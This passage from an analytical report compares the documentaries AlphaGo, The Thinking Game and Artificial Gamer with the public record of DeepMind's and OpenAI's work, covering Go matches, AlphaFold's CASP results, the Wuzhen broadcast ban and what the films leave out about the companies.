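where Q is how well the move had turned out in earlier explorations, P is the policy network's probability, N is the number of explorations from that position so far, n is the number that tried this particular move, and c is a constant. A tiny P puts a move near the back of the queue. But as N grows, the program eventually tries it, and if the results are good, a high Q brings the program back to it again and again. AlphaGo then plays whichever move it has explored most. With Move 37, looking ahead outweighed the habit of imitating humans.

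The film presents the move as a turning point, showing confused commentators, then Fan's slow change from shock to delight, and then Lee, who returns and thinks for more than twelve minutes. Lee did find the move important. On DeepMind's page, he recalls thinking of AlphaGo as a machine for calculating probabilities until he saw it, and concludes, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." But a speaker in the film goes further and says that the game "turned on its axis" at that moment. The film also includes Lee saying after the game that he had never felt ahead. It's hard to see how one move could have turned a game that he didn't think he had been winning.

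### Move 78

Lee attacked early in the third game and lost again. Fan says sadly that Lee wasn't playing his own game, and Go Magic agrees that changing style under pressure rarely works. Having lost the match, Lee relaxed. In the middle of game four, he was about ten points behind when he played a "wedge", a stone placed between two of his opponent's. The Chinese professional Gu Li called the move divine. AlphaGo's position soon collapsed, and Lee won.

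In the film, the researchers find that the policy network assigned Move 78 a probability of 0.007%, or about 1 in 14,000. One of them rounds this to 1 in 10,000 and takes it to mean that only one person in ten thousand would have found the move. The figure doesn't show that, because the network had learned largely from strong amateurs and is a poor guide to what Lee, one of the best players in history, would do. Lee said it was the only good move he could see.

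With the numbers rounded, the two moves look like a pair, an inspired move by AlphaGo followed by one by Lee. One speaker says "Move 37 begat Move 78". But according to Go Magic, modern programs show that Lee's move shouldn't have worked and that AlphaGo was still comfortably ahead after it. AlphaGo lost because it answered badly. Hassabis gave a similar account on Twitter at the time. He placed the mistake at move 79 and said AlphaGo's estimate of its chances of winning was around 70% until it dropped sharply at about move 87.

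The film leaves viewers with the opposite impression. One of the researchers reasons that AlphaGo can't really have been winning if it couldn't convert its position into a win. But players often lose from winning positions. The filmmakers couldn't have checked with today's programs, though they could have used Hassabis's posts. Move 78 was still an excellent practical move, because Lee was short of time and set AlphaGo a problem it couldn't solve.

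Lee has been less romantic about his win than the film. After the game he said that AlphaGo had two weaknesses, playing worse with the black stones and handling unexpected moves badly, according to DW's *Lee scores first victory against AlphaGo*. CNN (2019) reported that he later attributed the win to a probable bug. "Bug" may be the wrong word for a gap in what a program has learned, but it fits the scenes in London better than "God's Touch", DeepMind's name for the move.

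There is also little evidence that Move 37 helped Lee find Move 78. In a March 2024 interview with Google Korea, he explained his recovery by saying that he was exhausted after three defeats, felt more at ease because of them, and drew strength from messages of support. The Asia Business Daily's report on the interview, *It Felt Like Playing Tennis Against a Wall*, mentions no lesson from AlphaGo.

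Kohs told the audience at the premiere that game four was when "I knew I really had a film", but his producer, Krieg, dates that realization to their second day in Seoul, before Lee had won a game. Without Lee's win in game four, the film would have been a story of steady defeat. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* called even the 4–1 result a "rout".

For game five, Lee asked to play Black, which gave AlphaGo the colour it seemed to handle better. Much of the film's suspense here comes from DeepMind's team, who think AlphaGo is misjudging the position and may embarrass them. AlphaGo wins, and the film concludes that nobody in the room knew Go well enough to judge its play. That conclusion is partly fair. AlphaGo chose moves to maximise its chance of winning, regardless of the margin, so it would pick a 99% chance of winning by one point over a 95% chance of winning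 by twenty. This explains many of the moves that looked slack to commentators. But Hassabis wrote on Twitter during the game that AlphaGo had made a bad mistake early on and was trying to claw its way back, so the doubters were right about some things.

### What Lee gained from losing

At the end of the film, Lee says he is thankful to have found the reason he plays Go. Another speaker says playing the machine expanded Lee's "humanness" and hopes the technology will do the same for everyone. Fan speaks last. In shira.club's *AlphaGo (2017) English Subtitles*, he says of the story that "maybe it's just the beginning", and he says AlphaGo showed him something beautiful.

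Fan seems to have meant it, having gone from humiliation to helping improve the program. But he also advised DeepMind, refereed the match in Seoul and served as the film's main guide to the games. The film shows that he was working with DeepMind, so viewers can allow for that, but it has no equally prominent guide from Lee's side.

Lake's review quotes Lee as saying that AlphaGo will show humans things they never discovered, but in the film Fan says this. The ending puts Lee's gratitude next to Fan's optimism, so even a careful viewer can easily mix them up.

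Lee retired in November 2019. He told South Korea's Yonhap news agency that even if he became the best player through frantic effort, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated." A month later he played a farewell match against HanDol, a South Korean program. The Korea Times reported that he received a two-stone head start in the first and third games and none in the second. He won only the first. He has kept giving AI as his reason for retiring, though it may not have been the only one, because he had been in a dispute with Korea's professional Go organisations since 2016.

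Lee sounded much happier in *8 years later* (2024), his post on Google's blog accompanying a visit to its Korean office. He wrote that Go had become even more popular in Korea after the match, that students could learn far more by studying AI's games, and that he was "quite optimistic" about the technology, as long as people set clear principles for it. Yet in a Google Korea interview published around the same visit, he said AlphaGo had played so well that it made him feel alienated. He used to think of Go as an art in which two people create a masterpiece together, but learning from AI felt like looking at an answer sheet. He said he would still learn the game if he were born again, but doubted he would turn professional.

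Lee was blunter with The New York Times a few months later. "I could no longer enjoy the game," he said. "So I retired." He said that losing to AI felt, in a sense, as though his entire world was collapsing. Google had an obvious reason to prefer the cheerful version, and a newspaper may have wanted a sadder one, but he had already told Google much of his regret. Most likely, he has mixed feelings and the film recorded him on a day when he felt more positive.

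The film came out two years before Lee retired, so Kohs can't be blamed for leaving the retirement out. Lee's gratitude at the end of an extraordinary week was probably genuine. But the film is wrong to present this one moment as the lesson of the whole match, and people who watch it today don't learn what happened next.

### What the players wanted

The film also presents AlphaGo as good for Go itself, and one speaker predicts that its lessons will influence how people play for the next thousand years. Xerxes Minocher, a researcher at Haverford College, studied how players responded. Minocher collected 837 posts with "AlphaGo" in the title from r/baduk, an online forum for Go players, and read them alongside the American Go Association's monthly newsletters and DeepMind's papers and blog posts, covering 2016 to 2020. Minocher grouped the material by theme and interpreted it, but did not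 try to measure how common each opinion was.

Soon after DeepMind announced Fan's defeat, players on the forum hoped AlphaGo could review their games, create practice problems and improve their endgames. They also understood that a program could beat everyone without finding the best possible way to play. Their view was more modest and practical than that of a *Nature* editorial of January 2016, which compared such a machine to an oracle and said it would "demand faith".

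But players couldn't use AlphaGo. DeepMind published some of its games and its methods, but never released the program or the numbers its networks had learned. So players and programmers built their own version. In October 2017, the Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto estimated that reproducing AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned without human games, would take about 1,700 years on one ordinary computer, and he asked for volunteers to share the work. By the time their program, Leela Zero, stopped training in February 2021, 59 people had contributed code and the program had played more than 21 million games against itself. Michael Redmond, one of the match commentators in the film, has since used it to analyse AlphaGo's games.

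Minocher also cites a 2021 study by Shin and colleagues that compared 1.3 million moves by professional players. South Korean professionals doing military service had no access to AI programs, so the researchers could compare them with professionals who did. Seeing AlphaGo's moves alone was not enough to improve players' decisions. Players with access made better decisions only after open-source programs let them see how AI evaluated different moves.

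These findings support the film's claim that people can learn from such machines, but credit also belongs to the volunteers who, after DeepMind showed what was possible, worked for years to give players something they could use. According to Seoul Shinmun (2026), Lee said in a lecture that year that AI had widened the gap between players because the best ones make better use of it.

The forum's users are mostly American and English-speaking, and those who put AlphaGo in a post's title were probably more curious about AI than the average player. Minocher's study is therefore weak evidence about Korean professionals, whose livelihoods and status were at stake. It is still good evidence that players quickly raised the question of access, which is absent from the film.

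### Praise, complaints and a sad victory

Critics mostly liked the film. Speiser (2018) gave it four stars out of five in Film Threat and praised the music, the editing and the choice of Fan as a guide. Speiser also accepted its message that playing AlphaGo had strengthened the two men's spirit. Crosbie, who had covered the match overnight as a reporter, thought the documentary conveyed the tension even better than the live broadcasts.

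The Verge's *How will we face being defeated by machines?* admired how the film follows Lee from confidence to disbelief, but found the last part slow and the story "a little by-the-numbers". It thought the score manipulated viewers' emotions as a reality show would. It also doubted the moral, because most people whose jobs AI affects won't get a fair contest with clear rules and are more likely to face a rating they can't dispute or a decision nobody will explain.

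Sloan Science & Film's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* made a related complaint that Kohs seems to "buy into" the idea that machines will make us better humans and rarely looks beyond the conference rooms. The reviewer still found it amazing that Kohs was there at all.

The philosopher Carissa Véliz took almost the opposite lesson from the film. In *A Sad Victory*, published by Practical Ethics, she writes that she had read about the match in 2016 without feeling much. When she watched the film three years later, she was astonished by how sad everyone looked, including the winners. AlphaGo's win didn't feel to her like curing a disease or landing on the moon, and she wondered whether people would lose more from it than they gained. She suggests that the sadness may be a warning that technology is valuable only if it improves our lives, which AlphaGo and similar programs had yet to show they could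 do.

Véliz considers the objection that she may only have felt sorry for Lee. Any good sports film makes us feel for the loser, and this one adds close-ups and an insistent score. One reader also objected that knowledge can be valuable even if it doesn't make anyone happier. Both points are reasonable, and sadness at one Go match is weak evidence about whether AI is good for humanity. But the essay's account of what happened to Lee has held up better than the film's ending. The essay appeared in the year he retired, and in later interviews he described the kind of loss that Véliz thought she saw.

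### How far to trust the film

*AlphaGo* is most reliable where it uses footage shot before anyone knew what would happen. It shows the researchers in London worrying about the program's delusions, and their faces as its estimate of its chances of winning fell in game four. Nobody could have filmed these scenes afterwards, so historians would want the footage whatever they thought of the rest of the film.

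The film's interpretations need more checking. It also leaves out how much computing power AlphaGo needed, DeepMind's decision to keep the program to itself, and Fan's two informal wins. The first two omissions clearly count against it. Including these facts would not have spoiled the film, and each would have made DeepMind's achievement seem a little less magical. But the filmmakers included DeepMind's worst moment of the match and built the climax around it, which most promotional films would not do.

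## The Thinking Game compared with the record of DeepMind's work

*The Thinking Game* gets its most important event right, AlphaFold's success in the 2020 CASP contest. The film is less reliable about how DeepMind went from playing games to developing AlphaFold, and about whether AlphaFold brought the company closer to AGI. It also leaves out most of what DeepMind did outside its research teams.

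### From Pong to proteins

Machine-made summaries from Video Highlight, Deciphr AI and Wordspike cover the whole film and largely agree on the order of events. The film opens with someone asking a chatbot for help with code. Hassabis soon explains that his life's goal is to solve AGI and to use AI on the hardest problems in science along the way. He and Shane Legg, a fellow researcher, start a company because academics at the time find AI almost embarrassing. Peter Thiel, their first big investor, wants them in Silicon Valley, but Hassabis insists on London.

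Their program at first plays Pong so badly that the team has doubts, but it learns the game and then dozens of other Atari games. DeepMind needs more computing power and sells itself to Google for £400 million. AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol and then Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player. Its successor, AlphaZero, learns chess without studying any human games.

The film goes back to Hassabis's childhood only after that. When he was about 12, he was so tired at a chess tournament in Liechtenstein that he resigned a drawn game. He began to wonder what the 300 people in the hall could do if they worked on cancer instead. As a teenager he worked on the computer game Theme Park, and he turned down a million pounds so that he could go to Cambridge. The film mixes these memories with DeepMind's later work on StarCraft, a fast war game, before it gets to proteins.

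The childhood comes so late that it looks like the source of everything the audience has already seen. This order also makes a gap easier to miss. None of the three digests mentions Elixir Studios, Hassabis's earlier games company. Kahn (2020), in *Know when to fold ’em*, reports that Hassabis founded it in 1998 and that it made two award-winning games but eventually sold its intellectual property and shut down. A failed company would have suited a film about persistence, but it would have interrupted the simple story of his path from chess to Cambridge to DeepMind.

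The link between Go and proteins predates the film, though. Kahn describes a documentary crew's footage from 13 March 2016 in which Hassabis, walking through Seoul at night with David Silver, says, "I'm telling you, we can solve protein folding." (Kahn calls this a celebratory stroll, but AlphaGo had lost game four that day.) Hassabis had been interested in protein folding since at least 2009, when he heard about Foldit, an online game in which ordinary people compete to fold proteins.

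### What the games proved

In the film, DeepMind's researchers treat the Atari program as an early example of general intelligence. It received only the screen's pixels and the score, and one researcher says, "We could just take a game that we have never seen before." This is a fair description of the method, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so the network trained on Breakout had not learned to play Pong.

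The method also failed on some games. Holloway's *DeepMind* says that it reached superhuman level on most of the 57 games DeepMind tried, but scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, because that game requires concepts people learn over a lifetime. A person who sees a key and a locked door knows what to do, but the program had to find the right sequence of moves by chance before it could score, and it never did. By 2020, while Kohs was still filming, DeepMind had a program that beat a human benchmark on all 57 games.

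In the film, a researcher says AlphaZero could start the morning playing randomly and be superhuman by tea. DeepMind's paper supports this, reporting that AlphaZero overtook the best existing chess program after about four hours. But the company used about 5,000 of Google's AI chips to generate the practice games, so AlphaZero played far more chess in those hours than any person could in a lifetime.

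Wordspike's digest gives the score for AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, as 10–0 against professionals. AlphaStar won those ten games in private in December 2018. In a live game the next month, one of the same professionals beat a new version that had to move its view around the map, as people do. The digest also lists AlphaStar at 800 useful clicks a minute, compared with 300 to 400 for a professional, which raises the question of how many battles it won by being faster rather than smarter. DeepMind later limited the program's speed, and it still ranked above 99.8% of players.

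The step from games to AlphaFold is the weakest part of the film's argument. According to Kahn, DeepMind first expected to solve protein folding as it had solved Go, with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. This didn't work well. There were even more possible folds than Go moves, and the program had no opponent to practise against. The team switched to supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers. Biologists had already collected about 170,000 protein structures in a public database, the Protein Data Bank.

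Kahn cites an estimate that working out one protein structure with X-rays takes about a year and $120,000. At that price, DeepMind's training examples would have cost around $20 billion to produce. The film explains that the data came from decades of laboratory work, but AlphaFold depended at least as much on that work as on anything DeepMind learned from Go.

In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, Hassabis (2024) makes a better case for continuity. He argues that playing Go and predicting protein structures both involve finding the best answer among an enormous number of possibilities, and that DeepMind's systems for both learn a model and use it to guide the search. That describes AlphaGo exactly but fits AlphaFold more loosely, because the 2020 version produces one shape and refines it a few times, rather than comparing thousands of candidate shapes as AlphaGo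 compares moves.

AlphaFold is also poor evidence of progress towards AGI. AlphaZero was exciting because DeepMind had removed human knowledge of the game, whereas AlphaFold improved when the team added human knowledge. Hassabis said in Scientific American's *One of the Biggest Problems in Biology Has Finally Been Solved* that DeepMind added biologists, chemists and biophysicists for the second version, and the Nobel lecture mentions physical and evolutionary constraints in its design. AlphaFold is superb at predicting the structures of molecules but can't do anything else. It supports the more modest half of Hassabis's goal, to use AI as a tool for science.

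### How CASP scores a prediction

John Moult, a biologist at the University of Maryland, created CASP in 1994 because scientists had no unbiased way to compare programs that predict protein structures. It takes place every two years and uses unpublished structures, so no team can adjust its program to fit the answers. Outsiders score the predictions in *The Thinking Game*, whereas the running score in *AlphaGo* was the program's own estimate of its chances.

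Their main measure is the global distance test, or GDT. The judges lay the predicted chain over the measured one as closely as they can, and then check how far each amino acid is from its correct position. They use four limits of 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, a little less than the width of a carbon atom). The score is

GDT = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

where P1 is the percentage of amino acids within 1 ångström of the right place, P2 the percentage within 2, and so on. For example, if 60% are within 1 ångström, 80% within 2, 95% within 4 and all of them within 8, the prediction scores 83.75.

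A score of 92 therefore doesn't mean that 92% of the protein is right, although a chart in Hassabis's lecture labels the scale "percentage accuracy". The test also uses only one atom from each amino acid, in the backbone of the chain. The side chains that stick out from the backbone often matter more to someone designing a drug.

In the film, someone explains that a score above 90 would count as solving the problem. Moult had suggested roughly that threshold because measured structures aren't perfect either. Proteins flex, and two laboratories can get slightly different shapes for the same protein. Above about 90, it is hard to tell whether a remaining difference comes from an error in the prediction or in the experiment.

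### Two contests

DeepMind first entered CASP, the protein structure prediction contest, in 2018. Its program used evolutionary evidence, as other scientists already had. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other, so comparing related proteins from many species suggests which amino acids are close together. Most researchers tried to predict whether each pair touched. DeepMind's network predicted the distance between them, which provided more information, and a second network predicted angles. Conventional software then built a shape that fitted both sets of predictions.

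AlphaFold won comfortably. For the hardest proteins, those with no known structure to use as a template, its typical score was just under 60, compared with about 40 for the best teams two years earlier. It produced good models for 24 of 43 such targets, while the next best method did so for 14.

A researcher in the film says the AlphaFold team beat the second team by nearly 50%. This is true of the contest's ranking points, which measure how far each team was above the average. On the hardest targets AlphaFold had 52.8 points and the runner-up 36.6, a lead of 44%. The researcher's figure doesn't mean that AlphaFold's structures were 50% more accurate, though viewers might assume so.

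The film is frank about how little use this victory was to biologists. One researcher describes the team as "the best in the world at a problem the world's not good at". DeepMind then assembled a new team and rebuilt the program so that a single network predicted a finished structure from a protein's sequence and related sequences. The crew filmed much of the last stage of this work during the pandemic, including the team's struggle with ORF8, a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19.

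In the 2020 contest, AlphaFold's median score was 92.4 over all targets and 87 for the hardest ones. DeepMind reported in *Nature* that AlphaFold's median error along the backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. The error across all atoms was 1.5 ångströms. Hassabis says in his lecture that predictions needed an average error below 1 ångström to be useful to experimenters, so AlphaFold narrowly met his standard for the backbone but missed it for the whole molecule.

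AI 101's *Thinking Game*, a university course page about the film, doubts that DeepMind had any breakthrough insight and attributes its success to computing power. It cites a scene in which an engineer suggests using an entire data centre for months. But DeepMind reported training the final network in about eleven days on 128 processor cores, a small amount of computing by the company's standards. The many failed versions must have used much more, and few universities could have afforded them. Still, a university team came close to matching AlphaFold in 2021, within months of learning roughly how it worked, which would not have been possible if computing power had been the main obstacle.

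### Was the problem solved?

Google's announcement of the film's free release says the team "had solved a 50-year-old grand challenge". In the film, a speaker says, "After half a century, we finally have a solution to the protein folding problem."

The judges said much the same. *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn't End It* (Saplakoglu, 2024) describes hundreds of scientists watching the conference from home in December 2020. Moult told *Nature* that "in some sense the problem is solved", and the organisers announced that AlphaFold had matched laboratory accuracy for about two-thirds of the proteins. They had other reasons too, since AlphaFold's models had helped experimenters work out structures they had been unable to solve, including one that a German laboratory had been attempting for a decade. Where AlphaFold's predictions differed from some measurements, Moult thought the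 measurements might be wrong.

But the organisers qualified the claim in their report on the contest, calling the results a solution to the classical problem "at least for single proteins". Many proteins work in groups, and AlphaFold wasn't designed to predict how they fit together. Its accuracy also falls sharply when it can find fewer than about 30 related sequences. DeepMind didn't fully meet the challenge if it was to predict a structure from a single sequence, without evolutionary information.

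The more basic objection is that predicting a protein's final shape doesn't explain how it folds. In a 2012 review in *Science*, Ken Dill and Justin MacCallum divided the folding problem into three questions: which physical forces make a particular sequence take a particular shape, how it folds so quickly, and whether a computer can predict the shape. AlphaFold answered only the third.

In his lecture, Hassabis describes a problem that AlphaFold leaves unsolved. A typical protein could take an estimated 10^300 shapes, and trying them all would take longer than the age of the universe, yet real proteins fold in milliseconds. The physicist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out this paradox in the 1960s. Hassabis infers that something about the energies of the different shapes must guide the protein towards the right one. AlphaFold doesn't show what that is, because it learns which shapes go with which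 sequences and doesn't track a real chain as it folds.

Someone who only wants to know where a drug might attach can usually ignore this. It matters more for diseases in which proteins misfold and clump together, such as Alzheimer's, which is one of the film's examples of what a solution could help cure.

Most scientists now use a narrower name for what DeepMind did. The Nobel committee honoured Hassabis and Jumper for "protein structure prediction", and James Manyika uses the same phrase when introducing the interview in Hassabis and Manyika (2026), *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*. The broader claim was already common among scientists in 2020, but the film could easily have explained the difference in a sentence.

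The film is also too optimistic about what AlphaFold will lead to. One speaker guesses that every achievement in biology and chemistry will be related to it in some way. Jumper was more careful on Google DeepMind's podcast, where he pointed out that a protein structure costs about $100,000 and a drug about $1 billion. So even free structures would remove only a tiny part of the cost of a drug.

### Two hundred million structures

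In the film, DeepMind decides after the contest to give its predictions away. The release took longer and happened in more stages than viewers might think.

| Date | Release | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 15 July 2021 | AlphaFold's code, with the paper in *Nature* | None (code only) |
| 22 July 2021 | First public database, built with the European Bioinformatics Institute | About 350,000 structures, covering nearly all human proteins |
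| 28 July 2022 | Expanded database | More than 200 million structures |

Wordspike's digest dates the release of all 200 million predicted protein structures to 2021, a year too early. The digest may have introduced the mistake itself, but a viewer could easily make it if the film moves quickly from the decision to the final total.

An anonymous post on Rimgo describes a meeting in the film where someone tells Hassabis that AlphaFold could predict all known sequences, around 1 to 2 billion, in about a month. The AlphaFold database has never been that big. The figure in the film presumably includes sequences that scientists have found in soil and seawater without identifying the organism, while DeepMind used the standard catalogue of proteins. DeepMind also left out viruses and very long chains, so Hassabis slightly overstated the database's coverage in the lecture when he described it as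 "all 200M+ proteins known to science".

The predictions also vary in quality. At the time of the big release, the European institute rated about 35% of them as highly accurate and another 45% as good enough for many purposes. Researchers shouldn't rely on the remaining 40 million or so, but this is much less of a problem because AlphaFold marks the regions where its predictions are uncertain.

DeepMind's decision to share the program looks a little less spontaneous in light of competition from another laboratory. DeepMind gave few details in December 2020, and scientists complained. David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington used what DeepMind had revealed to build its own program, which it described publicly in June 2021. DeepMind released its code a month later, on the day Baker's paper appeared in *Science*, though it may have planned to do so anyway. None of the digests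 mentions Baker, who won the other half of the Nobel Prize for designing new proteins.

### The broadcast from Wuzhen

AlphaGo played Ke Jie in the Chinese town of Wuzhen in May 2017 and won all three games. According to Second Brain's notes on the film, China "cut the broadcast mid-game" and this became the country's "Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. The scene suggests that officials stopped the broadcast because their champion was losing to a machine.

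The authorities had in fact banned live coverage before the match began. A video editor at a Shanghai streaming company told Quartz that the company had sent staff to Wuzhen and had to call them back when it received the ban on 19 May, four days before the first game. Martin (2017), in *Chinese Fans Trash Blackout As Google AI Wins Again*, also reported that the order came shortly before the match. The order covered video, photographs and live text commentary. The Irish Times' *Computer wins first Go game but censorship leaves Chinese in dark* quoted a similar notice that barred all websites from carrying a livestream.

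Some viewers may still have lost the stream partway through. According to a New York Times report excerpted by the American Go Association, officials "cut off live streams" within mainland China. A site that had ignored the order could have been cut off during play, and people in the film might be remembering that. But the cutoff would have enforced an existing ban, and Ke's position on the board can't have caused an order issued four days earlier.

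Google's involvement is a more likely reason for the ban. The company had closed its Chinese search engine in 2010 after a dispute over censorship and hacking, and its logos were visible throughout the broadcast. One journalist told Quartz that the authorities had asked their publication not to mention Google's name. *China blocks online broadcast of computer go match* (Mcdonald, 2017) reports that Chinese newspapers and websites covered AlphaGo's win in the first game, but briefly and without naming Google. Officials probably would not have allowed that coverage if they had mainly wanted to hide a human defeat. They never explained the ban, though, so national pride may have played some part.

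The film's larger claim is that AlphaGo made China take AI seriously and started an AI race. This is partly right, because the matches made AI famous there, and Google said that 60 million people in China had watched the one in Seoul. But the government was already interested. MIT Technology Review's *China’s Go Masters and Researchers Are Optimistic about the Country’s AI Future* reported that AI had joined the national innovation strategy earlier in 2017, before Ke's match in Wuzhen. That July, China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The match was only two months earlier, which is very little time to write such a plan, so it probably did more to win support for the plan than to inspire it.

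### What a history of the company would include

Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Legg, and for years he ran the division that found practical uses for its research. The digests mention only the other two as founders. Suleyman is also missing from the list of people featured in the film, published with Mansel Stimpson's review in Film Review Daily. A digest might leave out a passing reference to him or a glimpse of him in old footage, but it would be unlikely to leave out an interview. Suleyman went on leave in 2019, soon moved to Google, and was running Microsoft's consumer AI business by the time the film premiered. That may explain why he isn't interviewed, but it doesn't explain why he is absent from the story of the company's founding. The Reviews Hub describes DeepMind as the company that Hassabis and Jumper established in 2010, although Jumper joined about seven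 years later.

The digests don't mention the National Health Service either. From 2015, the Royal Free hospital trust in London gave DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients for Streams, an app that warned doctors about kidney injuries. In July 2017, Britain's data protection regulator ruled that the trust had broken the law, partly because it hadn't properly told patients. The ruling wasn't against DeepMind, and the app didn't use AI, but DeepMind admitted that it had underestimated how complicated the rules were. In the film, Hassabis criticises the idea of moving fast and breaking things, and this was the best-known case in which people accused his own company of doing that.

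The most serious omission concerns DeepMind's relationship with Google. In the film, DeepMind worries before the sale that a commercial owner won't value research, but afterward it keeps its independence and culture. Google's promise about military uses adds to the impression that DeepMind is safe there. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that DeepMind had spent years trying to negotiate a separate legal structure, so that no single company would control its most powerful AI, and that Google had ended the talks. Kohs's crew was filming at DeepMind during these negotiations. He may not have known about them at the time, but the report appeared three years before the film's premiere.

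The film also makes DeepMind look less commercial than it was. According to Wordspike's digest, the sale to Google let DeepMind concentrate on pure research rather than products. Kahn reported in 2020 that DeepMind had a team helping Google with products, and that its technology was in Google Maps, Google's digital assistant and Android phones. Google paid for this work, and its parent company covered DeepMind's losses, which came to £470 million in 2018. None of the digests mentions that Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, in April 2023. The combined group built the Gemini models, which compete with ChatGPT.

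Even AlphaFold became partly commercial. Hassabis started Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to develop drugs with the technology. In May 2024, a month before the premiere, DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 without its code, and more than a thousand scientists signed a letter of complaint. DeepMind released the code that November for non-commercial use. A speaker in the film calls the company's results "gifts to humanity", which is fair for the first database but not for everything that followed.

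The filmmakers had time to add some of this. According to *The thinking game and DeepMind story* (Venkatarangan, 2026), the film closes with a title card about the Nobel Prize, which Hassabis and Jumper won four months after the premiere, so the ending was updated to include favourable news. By the standard for judging omissions, the failed talks with Google clearly count against the film, because they were unfavourable, public and central to a story it tells. The merger and the return to products also count, though less heavily. The NHS dispute is a less clear case, since it had little to do with AlphaFold or AGI.

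### A corporate video?

Leslie Felperin, in The Guardian, called *The Thinking Game* a "competent, fluent documentary" and an approachable introduction, but said it sometimes had the flavour of a "corporate video". Next Best Picture gave it two out of ten, compared it to an advertisement, and complained that critics of AI get only a few snippets of airtime. That complaint is reasonable, but the reviewer is unreliable on the science and seems to think DeepMind wanted to fight COVID-19 with a chatbot.

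Other reviewers were kinder. Rich Cline, in a four-star review quoted on Rotten Tomatoes, called the film "snappy and very fast-moving" and unusually accessible. The Reviews Hub called it "ultimately a celebratory film" with muted warnings, and meant this mostly as praise. Venkatarangan recommended it but found the story "too smooth" and wanted more about the setbacks and how the team got through them. The failures in the film are mostly scientific ones that the team later overcame. It includes fewer disputes that DeepMind lost or never settled.

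Stimpson gives the best defence of the film. He says Kohs set out to look back on a decade of research, not to debate the dangers of AI, and that the result is honest and never propagandist. Venkatarangan points out that 84 minutes can't hold much more. Scientists' work deserves its own film, and few directors have shown so well what it is like to spend years on a problem without knowing whether anyone can solve it.

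This defence would be stronger if Kohs had kept to the research. A film that began in 2016 and followed one team through two contests could have left out Suleyman, the NHS and the talks with Google without misleading anyone. But *The Thinking Game* also covers how DeepMind began, who invested in it, why it sold to Google and what it hoped to keep. Viewers will reasonably think they know how the arrangement turned out.

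## Films about OpenAI, with and without its help

OpenAI has never had a film like *The Thinking Game*. Most documentary footage of the company before ChatGPT comes from *Artificial Gamer*, which follows one research team, and from interviews with Ilya Sutskever that the Norwegian director Tonje Hessen Schei recorded for *iHuman*. Both directors gained access when few people outside the field had heard of OpenAI. Adam Bhala Lough asked for an interview after ChatGPT had made the company famous, and got no reply.

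### The Dota team

*Artificial Gamer* begins in August 2017 at The International, the yearly world championship of Dota 2, where OpenAI's program beat the Ukrainian professional Danil "Dendi" Ishutin twice on stage. *This Elon Musk-Backed Startup Just Used AI to Defeat a Pro Gamer* (Morris, 2017) reported the next day that Musk had praised the win on Twitter. But the program had played one-on-one on a reduced section of the map, as Creativity Squared's *In-the-Know* points out. Greg Brockman then announced that OpenAI would return in a year with a program that could play the full game, five against five.

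According to the film's publicity, the engineers were "given only one year". OpenAI set that deadline itself and missed it. At the 2018 championship in Vancouver, its new program lost to a Brazilian team and then to a team of Chinese veterans. The program beat OG, which had won that championship, in San Francisco in April 2019, 20 months after Brockman's promise. Even in that match, the teams could choose from only 17 of the game's nearly 120 characters.

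Some retellings merge the two events. The Computer History Museum's *Playing Games With AI* (2022) invites readers to find out who wins when the team takes on the reigning champions before 17,000 spectators at The International. OpenAI lost in front of the large crowd at The International, but it didn't play the champions until eight months later, before far fewer people.

The director, Chad Herschberger, also greatly overstated the program's practice when he told Science & Film that it had played for 180 million years. Anderson gives the film's figure as 180 years of play per day, and at that rate 180 million years would take about 2,700 years of training. OpenAI put the total at about 45,000 years for the program that beat OG. The training took ten months, and OpenAI declined to tell reporters what it had cost, according to Fortune (2019). OpenAI created a for-profit arm that March and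 said a main reason was the need to pay for computing.

Two of the engineers in the film, Susan Zhang and David Farhi, discussed it after a screening at the museum in March 2022. Zhang remembered the work as much more chaotic than it looks on screen. She had found a bug on the day of the finals and worked on it until the last second. The team kept a whiteboard listing all the code they were trying to put back together, which they called "the merge of doom", and nine times out of ten things didn't work. Farhi said they had worried about whether the program would run without crashing, let alone win. Neither had much reason to make the project sound worse than it was, so the film probably makes the work look more orderly than it was. The film is better evidence of who was there, and how they looked while their program was losing, than of how they built it.

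*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) credits Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor, who both appear in the film, with setting the project's research direction. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, Brockman, Pachocki and Sidor all resigned within hours, and they returned when he did. Pachocki replaced Sutskever as chief scientist the following year.

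Reviewers in 2021, before ChatGPT's release, treated *Artificial Gamer* as a film about esports. Vaughn (2021), in *Film Review*, complained that it covered AI only as far as the tournaments required. Anderson found it "somewhat inconsequential". After ChatGPT's release, Creativity Squared recommended it as a rare look at the people behind a very disruptive technology.

Herschberger said the film ends with a conversation about how the machine got beaten, and that the program was too rigid to apply old experience to new situations. He thought researchers would have to find ways to build in human knowledge. Sidor emphasized scale instead, saying in Y Combinator's *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* that the fastest way to improve the program was usually to scale up algorithms the team already had. OpenAI then built its language models by scaling up, but it trained them on an enormous amount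 of human writing, so Herschberger was partly right too.

### Who was behind *Artificial Gamer*

No one has said publicly who paid for *Artificial Gamer*. Apple TV's listing names two studios, North of Paradise and Milkhaus, and gives the copyright to AI in the Hat, LLC, which looks like a company set up for this one production. OpenAI therefore doesn't seem to own the film, whereas Google reportedly owns *The Thinking Game*. Two esports articles, Upcomer's *BeyondTheSummit Dota announces preview for Artificial Gamer documentary* and DLTV's *Released documentary about OpenAI development*, attribute the film to Beyond the Summit, a Dota broadcaster. It hosted a preview on 24 September 2021, five weeks before the general release, but Apple doesn't list it as a studio.

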